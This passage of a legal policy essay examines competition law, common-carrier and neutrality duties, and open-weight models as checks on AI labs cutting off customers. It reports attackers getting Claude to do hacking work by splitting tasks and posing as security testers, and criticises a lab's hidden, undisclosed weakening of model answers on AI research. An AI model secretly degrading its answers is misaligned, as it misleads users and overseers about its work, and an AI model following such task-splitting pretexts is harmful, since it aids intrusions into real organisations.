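Meta's dominance was easy to show because WhatsApp and Messenger together had between 60% and 70% of the European market for consumer messaging apps, and more than 80% of Italians used WhatsApp. People also can't easily switch apps unless their friends do too.

Exclusion from WhatsApp would have hurt some companies much more than others. ChatGPT had a huge audience outside WhatsApp, though an internal OpenAI document from June 2025 described ChatGPT's WhatsApp service partly as a way to "counter Meta's distribution advantage". Poke, made by the California startup Interaction, works only inside messaging apps, so in Europe it depended heavily on WhatsApp.

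Meta said it banned the chatbots because of limited capacity, much as Anthropic had said about Windsurf. GDN Online quotes a spokesperson saying that AI chatbots strained systems "that they were not designed to support". The Italian authority rejected this defence because Meta had produced no evidence. It added that rival chatbots sent less than 1% of the roughly 150 billion messages sent on WhatsApp each day, that Meta AI used the same infrastructure, and that OpenAI had offered, without success, to share the costs.

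The 1% figure is a bit less damaging to Meta than it looks. Most of the 150 billion messages pass between private individuals, while the chatbots used a separate business interface. Meta's complaint could have been about strain on that interface, but Meta had the data to show such strain and did not do so.

### A fee instead of a ban

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own case in December 2025, at first leaving Italy to the Italian authorities. It sent Meta formal charges on 9 February 2026. On 4 March, Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission announced on 15 April that it had provisionally found the fee had the same effect as the ban, and it extended its case to Italy (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026). In May, Meta offered a month of free access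 (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

That didn't satisfy the Commission either. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms in force before October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes Meta's ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for others and previously opened to them. The wording closely follows *Android Auto*. A company that disobeys such an order can be fined up to 10% of its yearly revenue, plus daily penalties.

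The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that the market could tip towards one company before an ordinary investigation ended. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, also stressed how little the order demanded, since Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January.

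Meta objected that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about price. Elcano once paid large sums for WhatsApp access and kept growing, so a fee doesn't necessarily exclude anyone. Ribera called Meta's fee unsustainable for competitors but gave no details. By restoring the old price of zero, the Commission avoided working out a fair one, the kind of task the Supreme Court warned American judges against in *Trinko*.

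Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May (2026), confirm that it appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order, but the law firm Steptoe points out in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that a court did suspend an interim order in 2001, in a case about the data company IMS Health. The Commission published its full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee restored real access.

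The main investigation is still open and has no deadline, though the interim order expires in June 2029 at the latest. Steptoe expects the outcome to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants. If the courts follow the 2025 *Android Auto* judgment, the Commission may not have to prove indispensability. The appeal could show how far that judgment reaches, which matters to any lab that sells API access in Europe.

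### The European test for a lab that sells API access

A lab's API fits the description in *Android Auto* at least as well as WhatsApp's business interface does. Meta built a messaging app and later opened it to businesses, while Anthropic sells API access so that other companies can build products with Claude. A European company in Windsurf's position might therefore have to prove only that Claude made its app more attractive, not that Claude was indispensable. That would be fairly easy if the company had recommended Claude to its users.

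The claim would still face three difficulties.

EU courts generally presume dominance at a market share of 50% or more, and the Commission has treated it as unlikely below 40%. Menlo estimates that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, which is right at the Commission's threshold, though shares in Europe may differ. A lab that held more than half of the market for coding models for a couple of years would find it much harder to argue that it wasn't dominant. A lab that led for six months and then lost its lead to Google would probably not be dominant.

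Google had to write one template, after which the charging app would have cost it almost nothing, whereas a lab has to provide computing power for every request. A judge could reasonably decide that Claude is an input like steel or electricity rather than a platform, and apply the *Bronner* test instead. The availability of Gemini would then defeat the claim.

But in an older European case, *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the dominant maker of a raw material for a tuberculosis drug decided to produce the drug itself and stopped supplying Zoja, an Italian drug maker that had relied on it. The Court of Justice held that this was an abuse of dominance. The Italian authority cited the case against Meta, and its facts closely resemble a situation in which a lab launches a coding agent and then cuts off a rival agent. A customer that a lab has already been supplying should therefore have a stronger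 claim than one that never had access.

Lack of capacity would be a better defense for Anthropic than it was for Meta, because Anthropic's shortage was real, at least by 2026. European law allows some favoritism in a shortage. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, BP cut deliveries to an occasional Dutch customer more than to regular customers, and the Court of Justice found no abuse. Kaplan made a similar argument when he spoke of customers who would work with Anthropic "sustainably." But Windsurf had been a regular customer until then, and Anthropic would have had to explain why it didn't reduce every customer's share instead.

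The fear that OpenAI would see Claude's answers is harder to classify, because it concerns neither the security of Claude's users nor a technical obstacle. A court might accept it as a legitimate commercial interest and then ask whether a contract term, such as a ban on training with the answers, would have been enough to protect it.

The relaxed test could also lead some labs to sell less access to begin with. A lab that opens its API to everyone may take on a duty to keep it open, while a lab that reserves its best model for its own apps from the start could still rely on the strict test. This risk seems small now because labs earn a great deal from their APIs, but it would grow if their own apps became more profitable.

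### Revive the doctrine, replace it or keep it strict?

Nikolas Guggenberger's *Essential Platforms* (2021) argues for reviving the American doctrine for large digital platforms. Guggenberger thinks the courts weakened a tool well suited to companies that control a bottleneck and can therefore decide who competes, and that requiring access would restore competition without breaking those companies up. This argument fits WhatsApp well, because no rival can build another network with the same users on it.

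Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of the leading American antitrust treatise, wants courts to abandon the essential-facilities doctrine. The treatise describes the doctrine as harmful and unnecessary because a duty to share gives rivals a reason to ask for access instead of building something better. In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), Hovenkamp prefers ordinary antitrust cases against particular conduct. A court that finds a violation can then order remedies such as interoperability (making rival systems work together). *The Public Network* (2008), by University of Virginia law professor Thomas Nachbar, instead examines non-discriminatory access rules as a subject in their own right, with a history outside monopoly law.

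Zapata Sevilla defends a strict standard for forcing access to AI models. The evidence on competition mostly supports this. Several companies have trained frontier models, and the leading models on OpenRouter changed completely within a year, so a legal duty to share based on one lab's lead could easily outlast that lead. A lab that had to share each new model with its rivals would also have less reason to spend billions on training it.

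That last argument is weaker for a lab that already sells access. Anthropic set its own API prices and expected to profit from them, so a duty to keep selling to Windsurf at those prices would have left the reward for training Claude intact and removed only the extra gain from choosing which competitors could have it. List prices also solve much of the problem of judges setting terms, because a court could order a lab to charge a rival what it charges everyone else.

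A sensible compromise would let a dominant lab refuse to start supplying a rival, but require a good reason for cutting one off on a few days' notice while continuing to serve others at the same price. European law is already close to this, and *Aspen* offers a narrow American version. Windsurf would still have difficulty proving dominance.

### Real security reasons and pretexts

A duty to supply rivals would probably create little direct risk of misuse. A claimant has to be a real company, identify itself in court and show that it competes with the lab, so a criminal who lost an account wouldn't sue. A court could also order supply on ordinary terms, with the same monitoring and safeguards as for other customers, and let the lab ban the company again if it found proof of abuse.

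The riskiest claimant is a rival lab that wants to copy the model. If the allegations about xAI are true, xAI kept using Claude's answers to train Grok even after Anthropic cut it off, so a court order giving it access would have made the copying easier. A dominant lab under such an order could try to block only the requests that look like copying, but it would have to find them among a great deal of ordinary coding work.

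A duty to supply could also change how labs treat customers who never sue. A lab that sees suspicious activity on a competitor's account may wait for more evidence before cutting off access, since a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. The delay would matter most with the newest hacking tools, because a few days of access could do lasting damage.

Both legal systems allow security as a defense, so a court has to decide whether security was the defendant's real reason. The Italian Competition Authority examined such a defense in December 2025 in a case against the airline Ryanair, which had blocked online travel agencies from booking flights on its website. Ryanair said it was protecting its computer systems and its customers' privacy. Inspectors found internal documents showing that it had designed the blocks to identify individual agencies, tracked them daily and switched their sales from "ON"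 to "OFF". It had also deleted the agencies' accounts but not other people's. The authority fined Ryanair about €256 million.

The same kinds of evidence could show that a lab's safety reason for banning a competitor was a pretext. Investigators could check whether the lab tolerated the same activity in other customers, whether the safety team or the sales team asked for the ban, and whether the lab's own app kept doing what the lab called dangerous. The lab's public statement would help little, since a lab would describe a pretext and a real concern in much the same way.

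The authority needed 32 months from the start of Ryanair's blocking to reach its decision. Other cases have taken longer:

| Dispute | Refusal or cutoff | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI and AT&T | Lawsuit filed in 1974 | Appeal ruling in 1983 | About nine years |
| Enel X and Android Auto | 2018 | Italian fine in 2021; Court of Justice ruling in 2025 | More than six years |
| Travel agencies and Ryanair | April 2023 | December 2025 | 32 months |
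| AI assistants and WhatsApp | Announced October 2025; in force January 2026 | Italian interim order in December 2025; Commission interim order in June 2026 | Two months and eight months from the announcement |
| Windsurf and Anthropic | June 2025 | None; Anthropic restored access in July | About six weeks |

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. If a security company sued over Mythos 5 and the case took as long as Ryanair's, the judge would decide in early 2029 whether the model had been too dangerous to share. By then the company would want a different model, and evidence about Mythos 5 would be of little use in judging the new model's risks. A judgment might still deter labs from using pretexts, and it could bring the company damages, but it wouldn't bring back lost customers.

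Interim measures are the obvious remedy for delay, and the Italian order shows that an authority can act before a cutoff takes full effect. But the authority has to decide on a first look at the evidence, when a pretext is hardest to recognize. That risk mattered little with WhatsApp, because the assistants had been there for years, and a mistake would have cost Meta some money and used some of its server capacity. A mistaken order to hand over a model that can break into networks might do harm that no later ruling could undo. The dispute over Fable's jailbreak suggests that a quick decision would be hard, since the government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger even though both had access to expert advice.

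Interim orders therefore suit a customer like Windsurf, which had been using ordinary models without any reported problem. They are a poor way to grant access to a restricted release like Mythos, where the dispute is over whether the claimant can be trusted with a model it has never had.

### People who have no claim

Even a quick and well-informed court could help only some of the people who lose access. The *MCI* test protects competitors, and the European refusal-to-supply cases protect competition in a market where the dominant company or its rivals sell something. Delphi didn't compete with OpenAI when it lost its account over Dean.Bot, and the voters who might have talked to the bot weren't in any market.

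Academic researchers have the same problem. A professor whose harmless questions about training methods trigger Fable's filter isn't selling anything, so competition isn't harmed in the legal sense. A company that trains models commercially would have a better claim, but Anthropic also has the most reason to refuse it.

Customers of an excluded competitor can also find it hard to sue. In *Trinko*, three of the nine justices would have dismissed the law firm's case because the firm was a customer of the injured rival, not the rival. Italian procedure is more generous, and the authority let two consumer associations take part in the Meta case. But that case was about competition among chatbots, so the associations couldn't use it to argue that people have a right to a particular service.

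Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair terms on its customers, whether or not they compete with it. A customer could argue that a ban without reasons or appeal is unfair. The customer would still have to prove that the lab is dominant, which is the hardest step for most complaints against a lab today.

Like the professor, the five-person security firm at first could not bring a claim because it did not compete with Anthropic. It needed Mythos as much in April 2026 as in August, but it became a competitor only in August, when Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security.

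## Common-carrier and neutrality duties: serving all comers on equal terms

A common carrier must serve everyone who asks and can pay, so a customer doesn't have to be a rival or prove that the company dominates a market. The duty would therefore cover customers whom competition law leaves out, such as Delphi and the professor whose questions set off Fable's filter. Ramzanali and Rajan list seven earlier works that discuss or call for this duty, or a milder one like neutrality, for AI models.

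### Who counts as a common carrier

English courts required innkeepers to take in travelers from at least the fourteenth century, and they put a similar duty on people who carried passengers or goods for hire. A customer whom a carrier turned away could sue without any statute. What made a business a carrier is less clear. Ray, in *Off the Rails*, a history of the doctrine, argues that courts before the 1870s recognized two groups:

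- **Businesses that offered to carry people or goods for the public at large.** Travelers and shippers were at their mercy, so courts made them serve everyone.
- **Businesses that used a privilege only the government can grant,** such as a legal monopoly, public money or the power to take land. They owed the public equal service in return.

Railroads belonged to both groups. Telegraph and telephone companies belonged to the group with government privileges because they needed other people's land for their wires. *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), a case about Chicago grain elevators, allowed regulation of any property in which the public has an interest. Ray blames that ruling for much of the confusion since. Some later courts have looked at market power. In a 1976 case about mobile radio, the federal appeals court in Washington instead asked whether a company serves all comers or decides case by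 case whom to deal with.

Labs don't fit any of these tests well. They carry no passengers or goods, and they didn't train their models with a government franchise. They probably lack market power too, given how quickly the leading models change. They come closest to meeting the 1976 test, since almost anyone with a credit card can open an API account. But they forbid many uses and choose the users of models like Mythos one by one.

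In *Uncommon Carriage* (2024), Reid, a law professor at Colorado, thinks the search for the right historical test is a mistake. Reid separates three questions: who should be a carrier, what rules carriers should follow, and how free speech protections limit those rules. Congress could answer the first two for AI without deciding whether a lab resembles a historical carrier such as a ferry. Free speech protections would still limit the rules it chose, and Ray warns that legislators can't take away a company's constitutional rights by defining it as a carrier.

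### A telephone line and a model

If someone phones a friend to ask how to break into a company's network, the friend supplies the answer and the telephone company only carries the call. If the same person asks Claude, Anthropic supplies both the service and the answer. David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, called telecom networks "passive pipes" for this reason. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, he still found the comparison between telecom and generative AI useful, though "highly imperfect".

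A telephone company can carry any lawful call with few moral objections, but a lab required to answer any lawful request would have to write things it objects to. The telephone system also handles crime differently. Federal wiretap law stops telephone companies from monitoring calls at random except to check the quality of service, and the police listen in with a court order. Lawrence reports that the three big American mobile networks together get thousands of requests a day from law enforcement. This works when the police already have a suspect, but a lab that waited for the police would miss cases that can be found only in its own logs.

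The history of telephone equipment is a better guide. AT&T's Bell System once barred customers from attaching other companies' devices to its lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ended the general ban in 1968, in a case about a device called the Carterfone. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, according to Lawrence, and the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem followed.

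AT&T argued that outside devices could damage the network. After it lost that argument, it made customers with such devices rent a protective connector from AT&T. In the mid-1970s, the FCC replaced the connector with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. AT&T's worry had some basis, but the company was judging the safety of its competitors' products and charging for the protection it required. A lab that competes with its customers and decides which of them are unsafe is in much the same position.

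### The Vanderbilt statute

Ramzanali and Rajan don't ask labs to serve all comers. They want labs to treat similar customers alike, and their proposal for Vanderbilt University ends with sample text for a federal law, based partly on the 1934 act that governs telephone companies. It has four parts:

1. **A general ban.** A lab may not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated customers" in price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability or the model versions it offers them.
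2. **Specific bans.** A lab may not bundle a model with a product the model doesn't need, favor companies it owns or invests in when computing power is short, or charge customers for switching models or using several. It also may not use an app maker's private business information to compete with that app.
3. **Disclosure.** A lab must post its prices, its policies on denying service and its rules on service quality, including who gets priority.
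4. **Exceptions.** These cover foreign adversaries, companies on government security lists, compliance with the law, and misuse.

The rule on scarce computing power responds to something that has already happened. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found a large cloud company had given a partner lab priority over a startup in supplying leading chips.

Labs could still charge more for faster or better service, as long as the tiers don't discriminate unreasonably. They could also refuse a whole category of use, since that treats similar customers alike. Delphi would still have lost its account if OpenAI turned away every political campaign.

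Unlike antitrust law, the draft doesn't require anyone to prove dominance. That would help small customers a lot, but the draft covers far too many companies. It defines a foundation model as anything that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, which could include a spam filter. The five-person security firm might itself become a regulated lab if it sold a small classifier. A threshold based on revenue or number of customers would fix this. The ban on bundles also looks too broad, since an ordinary Claude subscription combines the model with apps like Claude Code.

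Equal prices also don't guarantee equal treatment. If Anthropic raised its API price by $10 per million tokens for everyone, a rival coding app would have to pay the extra $10, while Claude Code's payment would only move money from one part of Anthropic to another. The draft does count a lab's own apps as customers, but a regulator would have to inspect the lab's accounts to see whether those apps bear the same costs as their rivals.

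The disclosure rules cover only general policies. A customer who loses access has no right to notice, an explanation or an appeal. Ramzanali and Rajan present the text as a starting point and leave enforcement to later drafters, who could choose the FTC, the FCC, state attorneys general or private lawsuits.

### The mistake in the misuse exception

The list of exceptions begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require a covered entity to", and each item has to complete that sentence. The first does so sensibly, exempting labs from having to provide access to a company controlled by a foreign adversary. The definition of such a company comes from the 2024 law on TikTok and covers companies with at least 20% Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean ownership. Anthropic could therefore keep its rule against companies that are more than half Chinese-owned.

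The misuse item begins "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, it excuses labs from protecting anyone against crime but doesn't let them refuse service to prevent it. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intended to allow such refusals. Elsewhere in the proposal they call it legitimate to deny access to terrorists and criminal groups, and they ask for an exception for misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

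A court might read the clause as intended. A lab could also argue that a criminal and an honest customer aren't similarly situated, or that banning the criminal is reasonable. But it would have to win that argument each time someone sued, so some labs would hesitate to ban an account they merely suspected. A better clause would state that nothing in the law prevents a lab from refusing, limiting or suspending service when it has documented evidence of such activity. Requiring documented evidence would give a regulator something to check.

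### Neutral Inference

Inference is the work a trained model does to answer a request. Besanson and Marcelo Celani proposed a set of duties called Neutral Inference in an essay on antitrust, and Besanson expanded it in April 2026. The duties would apply only to a lab that regulators had designated because apps depend heavily on its models, it competes with those apps, switching is expensive, and there is evidence that it discriminates. A designated lab would have four obligations:

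1. **Equal service quality.** Its own apps may not get materially better service than similar outside customers. The essay suggests flagging any gap of more than 15% in the slowest response times or the rate of refused requests that lasts for seven days. If 95% of Claude Code's requests finished within 10 seconds, and a rival app's took up to 12, Anthropic would have to explain the 20% gap.
2. **Records of routing.** When a model picks a tool or service for the user, the lab must record which ones it could have picked, which one it did pick and whether any commercial deal affected the choice.
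3. **Fair terms.** Prices and conditions must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the lab may not punish customers for also using its rivals.
4. **Justified restricted release.** A lab that keeps its best model for selected customers must publish its reasons in advance, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the technical conditions for a wider release.

The routing rule covers a problem that the Vanderbilt draft doesn't address directly. Someone who asks an AI assistant to book a hotel or publish a website may never see the alternatives, so a lab could favor its partners without refusing service to anyone.

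The rule on restricted release would have been hard to apply to Project Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of applicants might have qualified, and no lab can vet that many in a few weeks. Regulators would have to accept a queue and check whether competitors wait longer than partners.

The main weakness is how the rules designate providers. By Besanson's reckoning in April 2026, Google and OpenAI met all four criteria, but Anthropic met only three in coding, where nobody had shown that it served customers unequally, so the rules would not have protected an app that depended on Claude then. The quality test is also weak because it measures speed, errors and refused requests, so a deliberately worse answer would pass if it arrived on time.

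### No bill yet

No member of Congress appears to have introduced an AI neutrality bill by the end of November 2026, although there is no shortage of AI bills. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) counted more than 300 in Congress and about 1,200 in the states by February. Several proposals come close:

- **The National AI Charter Act** would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, much as national banks do, and would ban exclusive bundling. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), it is a framework that Jayapal released in October, not an introduced bill.
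- **The AI AGENT Act**, from a July framework by Senator Warner's office (2026), would open online platforms to AI agents. The duty to give access would fall on shops and social networks, not on labs.
- **A bill on online platforms** came from Senators Grassley and Klobuchar in June, as Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports. Ramzanali and Rajan thought an earlier bill from the two senators would probably cover AI models, but only after the FTC and the Justice Department had designated them.
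- **A Senate draft** described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would make AI companies owe a duty of care and would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could stop states from passing neutrality rules of their own.

States have filled gaps in federal neutrality rules before. California's 2018 net neutrality law stops internet providers from blocking or slowing particular services, and a federal appeals court let it stand in 2022. A federal court struck down the FCC's national rules in January 2025 because Congress hadn't clearly given the agency the power to impose them. An agency that tried to impose AI neutrality without a new statute could easily lose for the same reason.

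The EU isn't about to act either. Ramzanali and Wheeler think the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, suits the problem well, but the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI.

### Would equal treatment violate free speech?

Justice Clarence Thomas revived the common-carrier argument in April 2021, in a separate opinion in a case about President Trump's Twitter account. He suggested that some digital platforms resemble common carriers and that legislators might be able to make them serve everyone. Florida and Texas passed laws that year restricting large platforms' power to remove posts or users. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld the Texas law.

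In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither lower court had considered everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's speech, and that a state can't interfere just to get a balance of views it prefers. As Ray notes, the majority didn't mention common carriers. Justice Samuel Alito complained about the omission, and Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering the doctrine.

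A lab seems to have a better free-speech claim than a social network, because its model writes text instead of arranging other people's. But it is less certain whose speech that text is. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

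Whether a neutrality duty would violate the First Amendment probably depends on what it requires. A law that made Claude write campaign leaflets for every candidate would force Anthropic to produce political text, and courts would probably view it with suspicion, whereas a law that made Anthropic charge two coding apps the same price would regulate a sale. Supporters can't simply cite the 2016 decision that upheld net neutrality, because the court relied on the fact that internet providers pass on other people's content.

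Duties to explain decisions are in between. Florida's law required a detailed explanation for every removed post, which an appeals court thought too burdensome for services that remove millions of posts. Another appeals court upheld Texas's milder rules on notice and appeal. The Supreme Court told both courts to ask whether such duties unduly burden expression. A lab presumably closes far fewer accounts than a social network deletes posts, so it could explain each closure more easily.

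Carrier status could even work against free choice. Ray points out that courts might decide that carriers, because they have public duties, are bound by the First Amendment as the government is. A lab might then not be allowed to turn away a lawful propagandist.

### Would labs invest less?

Besanson accepts that strict neutrality would be a mistake, because a lab that can't earn anything extra from its own apps has less reason to build data centers. Besanson proposes tolerating quality gaps of 10% to 15%, but this range is a policy choice and isn't derived from the model.

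Besanson's estimate of the net benefit, $40 billion to $55 billion a year, deserves little weight. It depends on a guess that unequal service costs each user $8 to $25 a year. The arithmetic is also wrong, since subtracting the assumed 10% to 20% loss of innovation from the central figure of $66 billion leaves $53 billion to $59 billion.

The history of telephones offers some support for neutrality duties. Lawrence cites research that found more patents across the industry after the courts broke up the Bell System in the 1980s. The research also found no drop in high-quality patents from Bell Labs, the company's research arm, which many people had feared would suffer. But this evidence concerns splitting up a company rather than requiring it to treat customers equally. Lawrence also attributes routine upgrades more to competition between networks than to rules forcing them to share.

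Opponents can add that competition disciplines AI labs, because no lab leads for long. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that this may produce a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader can exploit its customers for a few months, long enough to ruin a startup. Brookings expects models to become more alike and cheaper, which will push labs to look for profit in apps. If so, each lab will have less power over its customers but more reason to favor its own apps.

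A neutrality duty burdens a lab less than a duty to share, because the lab still sets its own prices. But the lab can no longer favor particular customers. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Under the Vanderbilt draft, OpenAI could not give Harvey better service than a competing legal startup. OpenAI might invest in fewer startups as a result, but Harvey's competitors would have more reason to build on OpenAI's models.

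### What labs' own monitoring has caught

Serving all comers with an AI model carries a risk that telephone regulators never had to consider, because customers can misuse the model's output. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and traced it to a group that it believes the Chinese government sponsored. The group had used Claude to target about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign.

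The attackers split the job into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned the targets and contacted the authorities.

The operations that OpenAI stopped in October 2026 did less obvious damage. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. They also ran a front research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names.

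Both accounts come from the labs, and nobody knows how many similar campaigns they missed. Some break-ins had also succeeded before Anthropic acted. But only Anthropic could connect the separate requests, so a rule that discouraged it from monitoring requests or acting on what it found would have given the attackers more time.

Three designs are possible for a duty on labs, and they would have worked out very differently in these cases, in the Windsurf cutoff and in the case of Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research:

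| Design | Spying accounts | Fake journalists | Windsurf cutoff | Fable 5's hidden limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve all lawful uses | Banned, but only with good evidence of hacking | Hard to ban | Illegal | Illegal |
| Equal treatment with a safety exception | Banned at once if the exception is well drafted | Banned at once, as deceptive activity | Not excused by safety | Possibly legal without any exception |
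| Notice, reasons and appeal | Suspended at once if notice can follow | Suspended at once if notice can follow | Legal after a notice period | Illegal unless disclosed with each answer |

### Serving all lawful uses

A lab with a common-carrier duty like a telephone company's could still ban the spying group, since breaking into a network is a crime. It would first need to be fairly sure that the group was doing this, because real security testers send the same requests and truthfully give the same explanation. If banning the wrong customer meant a lawsuit, Anthropic would have had a reason to watch the accounts for longer before closing them.

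The influence campaigns would have been harder to stop. Writing an article is legal, and writing a hundred under invented names usually is too. OpenAI would have had to show that the operators were breaking a specific law, such as sanctions or rules on foreign agents, when it could see only a request for an opinion piece.

A duty to answer every lawful request would probably do the most harm by weakening everyday safeguards. Labs could no longer refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and a determined attacker could collect the pieces of an attack from individually lawful answers.

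In return, this design gives customers the most protection. Under it, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf or weakened Fable's answers, because coding tools and AI research are both legal. But a rule could protect those customers without requiring a lab to serve people who run fake journalist personas.

### Equal treatment with a safety exception

Under a corrected version of the Vanderbilt draft, Anthropic could have banned the spying group on the day it had evidence. The exception lists deceptive and fraudulent activity, so it would cover the fake journalists too.

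Safety wouldn't excuse the Windsurf cutoff, because neither the reported sale to OpenAI nor the shortage of computing power involved malicious activity or a security incident. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that Anthropic couldn't have cut Windsurf off. They are probably right, but they leave "similarly situated" undefined, so Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI differs from Cursor or Devin. That argument would be weak when based on an unconfirmed report and stronger after a completed sale. The statute should therefore compare customers by what they do with the model and the risk they pose, not by who owns them.

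A shortage raises a similar difficulty, because the draft stops a lab from favoring its affiliates, but Anthropic had no known stake in the tools that kept their access. A rule requiring labs to cut every customer's capacity by the same percentage would have been clearer. A lab 10% short of capacity would then give Windsurf 10% less, instead of almost nothing.

The hidden limit might have been legal under the draft even without an exception. It applied to every customer who asked for help building a frontier model, so Anthropic could say that it treated them all alike. Its own researchers kept full use of Mythos 5, but they are staff rather than customers. Anthropic had also disclosed the limit on its website, but in a passage of a 319-page document, which is a poor way to meet a duty to post policies where people can easily find them.

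If a customer proved discrimination, the outcome would depend on the exception's wording. The Vanderbilt list wouldn't cover building a language model, which is neither malicious nor illegal. Brookings would make its non-discrimination rule subject to "national security and safety protections", which could easily cover the limit, especially after Anthropic added its argument about foreign adversaries.

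An exception to the neutrality duty should depend on how a lab limits service as well as why, so that it protects open refusals but not secretly weakened answers. The rule would need one narrow allowance, letting a lab mislead a particular suspected attacker for a few days while it investigates.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

A procedural duty would let the lab choose its customers but require it to explain why it drops one. The EU adopted a version for online marketplaces and app stores in 2019. It generally requires a platform to give a business 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before dropping it, with exceptions such as repeated violations of the platform's terms.

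Requiring 30 days' notice before every ban would be dangerous. It would have told the spying group that Anthropic had noticed it, and kept the group's accounts open for three times as long as the investigation took. Providers could instead suspend accounts first and explain afterwards.

The harm from each approach depends on how often labs suspend honest customers, which outsiders don't know. Suppose a lab suspends 1,000 accounts for suspected hacking, 50 of them honest, and a reviewer restores the honest ones after five days. Those customers lose a total of 250 days of service. If the lab had to give 30 days' notice and the honest customers cleared their names in that time, they would lose nothing, but the 950 attackers would gain 28,500 days of access. Notice would be the better rule only if a day without service harmed an honest customer more than 114 times as much as an extra day of an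 attacker's access harmed others. If half of the suspended accounts were honest, the threshold would be only 6 times. Labs should have to publish how many suspensions they reverse, because the best rule depends on that number.

When a lab cuts off a customer for commercial reasons, there is no attacker, so giving notice adds almost no risk. With 30 days' notice instead of less than a week, Windsurf would have had more time to move its free users to Gemini and buy Claude capacity elsewhere. Anthropic could still have ended the supply at the end of the month. Whether Windsurf also got new models during that month would depend on the rule, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra from Cursor during Cursor's notice period.

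A notice requirement would also have kept Anthropic from hiding the limit, because it would have had to mark each weakened answer. Anthropic could still have kept the limit, as it did after the backlash.

Explaining a ban can help an attacker avoid the next one. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding its limit, but it already tells API customers which category of safeguard blocked them. A category is enough for an honest customer to start an appeal, and the reviewer can see the detailed evidence in confidence. Attackers could file many appeals from new accounts, so the right to appeal might have to be reserved for customers who have confirmed their identity.

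The reviewer would need to be quick and independent of the lab. Besanson and Celani want fast dispute resolution, regular audits and penalties linked to a lab's revenue from running its models. They compare this approach to checking compliance rather than a decade of litigation. The penalties are needed because a lab could otherwise avoid giving notice by calling a commercial cutoff a security emergency. The customer would still lose service at first, but the lab would have to show its evidence within days, whereas a competition case can take years.

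## Open-weight models: access no lab can withdraw

Under competition law and neutrality duties, the model stays on the lab's servers, but the lab can withdraw access only for certain reasons. Customers can download an open-weight model and keep using it without proving that a lab is dominant or waiting for a regulator. But criminals can also keep a copy, and nobody can take it back.

### What a firm gains from its own copy

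Suppose the five-person security firm replaces Claude with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and runs it on its own machines. Moonshot can't cut off the firm's access because there is no account to close. No classifier checks the firm's requests unless the firm installs one, and nobody outside the firm has a log of its customers' code. The model may still refuse some requests because developers train models to do so, but anyone who has the weights can train it further to refuse less often.

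Moonshot can't quietly change the firm's copy either. The weights are a fixed set of files, and the firm can verify them with a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of a file does. Fable 5's hidden limit depended on Anthropic spotting certain requests and weakening the answers, which it can't do on a machine it doesn't run. A developer can still weaken a model during training, but once the weights are published, researchers have as long as they like to look for the weakness.

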